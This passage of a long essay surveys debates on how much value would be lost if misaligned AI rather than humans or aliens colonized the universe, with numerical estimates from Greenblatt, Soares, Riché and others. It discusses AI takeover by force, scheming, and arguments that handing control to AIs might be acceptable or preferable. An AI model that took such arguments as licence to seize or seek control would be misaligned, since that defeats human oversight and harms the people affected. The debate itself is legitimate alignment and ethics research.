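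When Barnett pressed him, Greenblatt roughly guessed that, by his own standards, control by other humans would achieve 5 to 20 percent of the value of the best use of the universe, and control by unaligned AI 1 to 5 percent. AI control is then worth a quarter as much as human control at the optimistic ends of both ranges, and a fifth as much at the pessimistic ends. These ratios are close to Christiano's 25 percent, but other combinations within the ranges give anything from 5 to 100 percent.

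Greenblatt's numbers also imply that most of the possible value is lost even if humans stay in control. If humans achieve 20 percent and AI achieves 5, preventing a takeover saves 15 percent of the possible value, while making the best use of human control would add another 80. MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *Better Futures* (2025). He puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century above 80 percent, but expects that even if we avoid it, the future will be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, raising the 10 to 12.5 would be worth as much as removing the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill assigns roughly zero value to a future after a misaligned takeover, which is lower than Greenblatt's estimate.

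### Would reflection bring people together?

Greenblatt ranks humans above AIs mainly because of what he expects each to want after long reflection. He cares about what he would consider good if he were much smarter and had thought about it for a very long time, and he expects thoughtful humans who did the same to reach fairly similar views. He considers present behavior a poor guide because human preferences may change far more in the next ten million years than they did in the last 2,000. He expects less agreement with AIs because their training may leave them with complex and specific values that leave out things we care about.

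Barnett has little faith in moral reflection because he sees a vast number of ways to reflect and no reason why most of them should reach the same conclusions. He asked why Greenblatt would trust other humans to do the reflecting but not AIs, and suspected that the only reason was their species. Greenblatt said he would be happy with anyone who arrived at the same views. So the two disagree mainly about whether AIs would do so.

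Forethought's essay supports some of Barnett's doubts. People may agree about morality today only because nobody has yet reflected for very long, just as people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten meters but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Some people would also refuse to act on their own conclusions. For example, someone might suspect that after long reflection they would decide to spend the money for their partner's birthday present on strangers, and buy the present anyway.

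MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another while AIs and aliens would not. If the best future is a very narrow target, shared human preferences are not precise enough to lead everyone to it. They think it more likely either that hardly anyone converges, or that something about morality itself leads many humans, aliens and AIs to converge. In both cases, the difference between humans and AIs matters less than in Greenblatt's estimates, but it doesn't disappear. If hardly anyone converges, humans might still have more in common with each other than with AIs. Even if convergence is broad, an AI that had seized power would still have to want to reflect and to act on its conclusions.

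If AIs could reflect better than we can, perhaps we should put them in charge on purpose. Greenblatt told Barnett that anyone who thinks so poorly of how humans will use their resources should be very excited about giving most of those resources to a carefully built AI successor with broadly reasonable moral views. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for such a handoff because humans rarely act on demanding moral arguments and would probably ignore an AI that advised them to take wild animals or digital minds seriously. The blogger guesses that a future without a handoff would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between moral views. Under a handoff, people could keep the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the cosmos.

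The blogger agrees with Barnett about human motives, but would hand over control only to AIs that were good at philosophy, coherent, and willing to keep revising their values, and only with strong evidence that they were not scheming. The blogger thinks giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, unless the alternative were even worse. People can therefore doubt that humans will use the universe well and still want to solve alignment first.

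### Two meanings of "unaligned"

Part of the disagreement between Barnett and his critics is over what "unaligned" means. Barnett calls an AI unaligned if it does not fully share the preferences of its creators or users. Employees are unaligned in this sense, since they would need little pay if they wanted exactly what their employer wanted, yet most are docile and fit into society. Barnett assumes that companies would keep training AIs to behave well even without alignment researchers, for instance by rewarding answers that people rate highly. He spelled this out only after Shah, who had imagined something far stranger, asked him for a definition. Even then, Shah suspected that he might agree with Barnett's position but would describe it as fairly successful alignment.

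The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two fears about AI. One is that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow governments, and the other is that AIs will come to steer the future by values unlike ours. To separate these fears, he imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one oddity is that they spend their own money on paperclips. A liberal society would normally leave the sect alone. The AIs that Barnett pictures as docile employees resemble this sect, and they fit a future in which AIs gain influence peacefully. But an AI that has seized power by force has shown that it isn't docile. In the case of a takeover, Greenblatt is right to ask what an AI would want, given that its training produced something able and willing to seize control.

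Existing AI systems offer some evidence about how strange future ones will be. Barnett guessed in 2024 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already more utilitarian than the average human. Bentham's Bulldog finds current AIs nicer and more reflective than people, and their answers to high-stakes questions more reasonable. These are impressions, but researchers could check them by carefully comparing AI and human answers to moral questions. This would show whether AIs have learned human moral concepts and can apply them. Even the critics mostly expect that they have and can.

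Such a test would show much less about what AIs would do with a galaxy. Companies train their models to give answers that people approve of, so a kind answer may reflect what the company wanted to hear. Even a sincere utilitarian answer could mislead, because someone who would sacrifice one person to save five may not want to create trillions of happy beings, as a total utilitarian would. Bentham's Bulldog also notes that current AIs lack stable preferences, so they may not yet have settled values to test. Barnett has argued that market pressure makes AIs "inhumanly altruistic", and Shah replied that this would itself make them unlike humans.

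Both sides made concessions. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett agreed that there are some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian on average than unaligned AIs, and he credited Greenblatt with exposing a real blind spot. Shah accepted that alignment work might be harmful by total utilitarian standards, and added that his own reasons for doing it were not necessarily utilitarian. Greenblatt said his points did not amount to a clear and strong case against unaligned AI. He called the existing arguments for human control relatively weak and found this embarrassing for the field.

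Barnett thought these concessions left his thesis standing. He put the chance that alignment work does harm by total utilitarian standards above 30 percent, and perhaps above 40. But a total utilitarian also has to ask how much better or worse the AI's future would be. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI-led colonization is better than human-led colonization, and that otherwise it is worth only a tenth as much. For the two to be equally good in expectation, the AI's future would have to be worth x times the human one in the favorable case, where

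0.4x + 0.6 × 0.1 = 1,

so x = 2.35. That is possible if AIs are very numerous or use matter very efficiently, as Barnett thinks they might. But he needs an argument for the size of the advantage as well as for its probability.

### Option value

This uncertainty may be a reason to wait. A commenter called calebp argued that even a total utilitarian who considers alignment roughly neutral should support it, and perhaps a pause too, because it preserves option value. Humans could still let AIs settle space and pursue their own values if that later looked good. Christiano gave the same reason for putting aligned AI first.

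Barnett replied that people will be replaced even if AI is delayed. If AI comes late, everyone alive today will die of old age and their descendants will take over. If it comes soon, people risk being replaced by AIs, but they might also live much longer and have more say over the future. He argued that delay looks like the neutral choice only to someone who thinks the values of the human species are special.

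Another commenter suggested a version of option value that doesn't depend on species, in which we should protect the range of ways the future could go. A premature and fairly weak AI might cause extinction or lock in bad values before better AIs could exist. This version avoids the charge of favoring humans, because even someone who hoped for an AI civilization would have a reason to be patient.

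Barnett is right that delay has drawbacks and that our descendants may not share our values. But they could still build AI and hand control to it, whereas an AI that had taken over would probably not hand control back. Bentham's Bulldog disputes part of this because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and suggests making any early handoff legally reversible. That would work only if the AIs honored the agreement after becoming powerful enough to ignore it. Greenblatt raised a more serious problem, which is that keeping the choice open is valuable only if our descendants will choose reasonably well. If, as Barnett expects, they would use nearly everything for themselves no matter what they learned about AI, there is much less to gain by waiting.

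## Aliens as the alternative, and what a misaligned AI would displace

If intelligent life has evolved elsewhere, aliens might settle the galaxies instead of humans or unaligned AIs. In that case, how bad an AI takeover would be depends partly on what the aliens would have done with those galaxies.

Nate Soares, who headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, compared four possible colonizers of space in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). He ranked humans with aligned superintelligence first, then humans who never build superintelligence, then a random alien species, and misaligned AI last. He expects a large drop in value at each step, though he is much less sure of the drop from humans to aliens.

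### Soares's odds

Soares sorted possible futures into seven categories and gave rough odds for each. As percentages, they come to:

| Outcome | Meaning | Humans without superintelligence | Random aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 1% | ~0 |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as filling space with flourishing civilizations of ordinary humans | 68% | 1% | ~0 |
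| Pretty good | At least as good as filling space with people about as happy as a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | 43% | ~0 |
| Conscious "meh" | No worse than empty space, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious "meh" | No worse than empty space, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 5% | ~0 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

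His odds for aliens, from strong utopia down to weak dystopia, are 1:1:40:20:25:5. These add up to 92, so the chance of a pretty good or better outcome is 42/92, or about 46 percent. For misaligned AI, he gives odds of 1:9 for a conscious future of little value versus an unconscious one. He called all these numbers unstable and off-the-cuff.

The scenarios are also somewhat artificial. In one, aliens who have already solved their own alignment problem arrive tomorrow and take over our part of the universe. In another, humans never build superintelligence and nobody conquers them, although Soares thinks humans without superintelligence would have a four in five chance of eventually losing to aliens or to an alien AI.

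Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI mainly because aliens would have evolved by a process broadly similar to the one that produced humans. He therefore expects them to care about at least some things we would recognize, though he thinks their values could plausibly overlap with ours a lot or hardly at all. He does not think a large overlap is plausible for an AI trained with anything like current methods, because that process is very different from evolution.

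He still doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious, and puts the odds at two or three to one against. To make it easier to imagine a technological species that feels nothing, he describes a time machine that takes random actions and restarts history until the world is full of paperclips. From outside it would look like a brilliant planner, although it does no planning and has no experiences. If many aliens are unconscious, many of their futures will contain no feeling, so he assigns more than a quarter of his probability for aliens to the unconscious category.

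Overlapping values can also make things worse. An AI that cares about nothing we care about has no reason to produce much happiness or misery. Aliens who evolved consciousness are more likely to have goals that involve conscious experience, and some might want other beings to suffer. Soares expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious aliens. He guesses that the overlap is good on balance. But he gives aliens a 5 percent chance of a weak dystopia and misaligned AI almost none, so someone who cares mostly about preventing suffering could accept his odds and still prefer the AI.

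One objection to the ranking is that it judges every future by human values. Soares replies that concern for all sentient beings is itself one of those values. He imagines meeting a species of ant-people who would happily lay eggs in our corpses and hold back only because we are well defended. He would still want humans to treat them kindly, even if they never reciprocated. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online material for a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts that superintelligence would produce horrifying outcomes even by a standard that welcomes strange alien civilizations.

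This answers the charge of prejudice, but the ranking still depends on predictions about what AIs will want. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett rejects the idea that unaligned AIs would have alien or random preferences. If he is right, they might resemble us more than a species with which we share no history. On Barnett's premises, colonization by AIs is no worse than colonization by aliens and may be better. He would also see little reason for a total utilitarian to expect aliens to do worse than humans, since he gives no extra moral weight to being human. He could accept that superintelligence makes the future much better, because that improvement comes from what a civilization is able to do.

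### The displacement argument

If aliens would use the galaxies reasonably well, an AI that takes them first does harm beyond Earth. A reader of Christiano's 2018 post concluded that an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than humanity blowing itself up with nuclear weapons. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, a forum thread, makes the same argument by imagining one advanced civilization for every hundred galaxies. A neighboring civilization could eventually settle our hundred if a pandemic wiped out humanity, but not if an AI had already turned them into paperclips.

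To see when the argument works, consider only the galaxies that a civilization from Earth would take. Let human-led colonization be worth 1 per unit of resources, alien-led colonization *a*, and AI-led colonization *m*. If nothing ever leaves Earth, aliens eventually take a share *s* of these galaxies and the rest stay empty. The three outcomes are then worth

human-led colonization: 1

AI-led colonization: m

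extinction without a successor: s × a.

An AI takeover is therefore worse than extinction when m is less than s × a. It is worse than human-led colonization whenever m is less than 1, whatever the aliens are like, because humans would displace them too.

A commenter in the thread quoted an estimate that amounts to s = 0.7. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI is worthless, then a = 1 and m = 0. The AI takeover loses the full value of 1, while extinction loses 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so preventing the takeover is about three times as important as preventing extinction. If the AI is instead worth 0.25, as Christiano guessed, the takeover is worse than extinction only if a is greater than 0.25 / 0.7, or about 0.36.

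This is a harder test for Barnett's claim that replacement by AI would not be an astronomical loss. An AI civilization now has to be better than what aliens would have done with part of the universe, not just better than an empty universe. But if alien futures are bad on balance, the test becomes easier. With a = −0.2, extinction is worth −0.14, so even an AI civilization with zero value would be better than extinction because it would keep the aliens out.

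The argument works only if aliens are much better than AIs, and some reasons for a low *m* also imply a low *a*. Shah's toy model, for example, favors humans because you know that your values are among theirs, which you don't know about either aliens or AIs. Soares does think aliens would be better than AIs, but he also suspects that alien control would be orders of magnitude worse than control by humans without superintelligence. If that means a factor of 100, *a* is at most 0.01 and extinction is worth at most 0.007. He would then have almost as much reason to fear extinction as an AI takeover. The displacement argument matters much more to people who, like Christiano, feel that an evolved species might deserve the universe about as much as we do.

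Aliens could also lose control of their own AIs. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves this way. If those AIs spread as widely as the other species do, and are worth as much as ours, the average value of whoever takes our galaxies is

(2/3) × a + (1/3) × m.

With *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, this is 0.67, and the loss from extinction is 1 − 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.53 rather than 0.3. With *m* = 0.25, the takeover is worse than extinction when *a* is above 0.41, rather than 0.36. If the AIs instead destroyed their makers without spreading, more cautious aliens could take the space, and the average would not fall.

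Christiano's test for a good successor also becomes harder to pass. The gamble in that test, between extinction and aligned AI, was worth 0.9 when extinction counted for nothing. Once extinction has some value, the gamble is worth

0.9 + 0.1 × s × a,

which is 0.97 when s = 0.7 and a = 1. The same correction weakens his case for trading places with simulated civilizations, because neighbors would eventually settle about seven of every ten worlds that extinction left empty.

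All of this assumes that the first to settle a galaxy can keep it, and that the AI spreads at all. A participant in the thread thought that many AI catastrophes would leave room for aliens, because not all of them involve a single powerful agent that expands in all directions. If there is only a 50 percent chance that a worthless AI expands, and aliens are as good as humans, the expected value after the takeover is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The loss from the takeover is then 0.65, still about twice the loss from extinction.

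Another commenter in the thread thought the argument might work even if aliens want very different things from us. On some decision theories, our choice to leave space for them is evidence that distant civilizations will leave space for others, including some that share our values. This resembles Christiano's case for the shuffle and has the same weakness for anyone who counts only the effects an act causes.

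### How much would aliens take?

The 70 percent figure comes from Lukas Finnveden, who estimated how common spacefaring civilizations are from two observations. The first is that we exist. Finnveden applied the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. There would be more civilizations like ours if life arose easily, so it strongly favors life being common. The second observation is that no aliens have reached our galaxy. If civilizations were extremely common, at least one would probably have arrived by now. Together, these observations suggest that civilizations are about as common as they can be without making the absence of aliens in our galaxy too surprising.

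Finnveden expected that if probes travel at 80 percent of the speed of light, other civilizations will have taken 95 percent of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives. If we never colonized the remaining 5 percent, others would eventually reach about 70 percent of it, and the other 30 percent would stay empty. The 95 percent doesn't affect the comparison between extinction and an AI takeover, because Earth loses those galaxies either way. But losing them makes everything Earth could do in space about twenty times less important relative to the interests of people alive now.

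The result depends heavily on how we should reason from our own existence, and there is no consensus about that. Someone who draws no conclusion from our existence can think that life is extremely rare, in which case *s* is close to 0 and the displacement argument hardly matters. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a later study of civilizations that expand at close to the speed of light, therefore considers several anthropic theories instead of relying on one.

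Soares drew a similar picture from the timing of life on Earth. If expansionist aliens will eventually fill the universe, new species can evolve only before the space runs out, which would explain why humans appeared fairly early in cosmic history. He inferred that the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away. Even if they are friendly, the fate of a sphere around Earth about 250 million light-years in radius depends on what we build.

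In 2025 Maxime Riché estimated that other civilizations would recover at least 84 percent of the resources humanity would otherwise have used. His figure depends on evidential decision theory, in which people consider what their choices are evidence for, including what exact copies of themselves elsewhere choose. A crowded universe contains far more copies of us than a nearly empty one, so our decisions matter more if the universe is crowded. The 84 percent is therefore partly a recommendation about which possible universe to plan for. Riché accepts that the claim may be quite wrong under causal decision theory.

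### Are other civilizations as good as ours?

Riché also argued that other spacefaring civilizations would produce about as much value per unit of resources as ours. He guessed 95 to 99 percent as much, mainly because we know too little about how human or alien ancestry would affect the far future to expect a large difference. He used a more cautious 90 percent in his calculations. Multiplying this by 84 percent gives about 0.75, so extinction would lose only about a quarter of the expected value of humanity's future.

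For people who care impartially about the long-run future, this would make preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics about 75 percent less valuable, although both would still threaten everyone alive. Alignment work would lose much less of its value, because an unaligned AI could keep aliens from colonizing the same space. Riché recommended focusing more on raising the chance that whatever leaves Earth is aligned, and less on raising the chance that anything leaves at all.

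He also saw a case for making misaligned AI less likely to settle space. Developers could train early systems to want to stay out of space, and remove that preference later if the systems proved safe and willing to accept correction. Riché calls this kind of work "Plan B", but it is nearly the opposite of Christiano's Plan B. Christiano hoped that if alignment failed, the AI might still do something good with the galaxies, while Riché wants it to leave them to someone else. Which plan is better again depends on whether *m* is greater than *s* × *a*.

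Riché presented his two hypotheses at the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion that Toby Tremlett organized on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. Tyler John, a philosopher and grantmaker, found it plausible that other agents would take most of the resources if any are within reach, but he thought it implausible that civilizations are similar in value. John can help steer humanity toward the futures he judges best, but he can't influence what aliens do. He also thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones.

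Riché answered that his claim was about the expected value each kind of civilization produces, not about control. John denied that he had misunderstood. Both points can be right. Suppose that human and alien futures are each worth 0.5 by default and s = 0.84. Human survival then adds 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. If people could raise the value of the human future to 0.6, survival would add 0.18. The influence John points to therefore does make survival more valuable, but 0.10 of that 0.18 comes from improving the future, which Riché also wants to prioritize.

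In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, MacAskill was sympathetic to Riché but raised a related difficulty. If humanity can make its own future much better or worse, it is arbitrary to assume that the future aliens create will match one particular version of ours. He thought we should compare our prospects with those of a randomly chosen civilization, and that we could reasonably conclude ours are quite a bit better or worse. He also said Riché's argument would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most about a factor of ten. Riché agreed, unless the universe is more crowded than he estimates.

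John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché said it would not, because aliens still have a chance to align their AI, while a misaligned AI has already failed. The size of the difference depends on how good that chance is. In one of Riché's scenarios, humanity has a 50 percent chance of aligning its AI. An aligned AI always leads to a spacefaring civilization, and a misaligned one does so half the time. The probability that a spacefaring civilization from Earth is aligned is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. If misaligned civilizations are worth nothing and aliens have similar prospects, extinction is worth 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 of an aligned human future, and a misaligned AI that takes the galaxies destroys all of that value. In his pessimistic scenario, humanity's chance of alignment is 1 percent, and extinction is worth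 only about 0.015. Anyone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless for every species therefore has little reason to worry about displacing aliens, since misaligned AIs would take most of the aliens' galaxies anyway.
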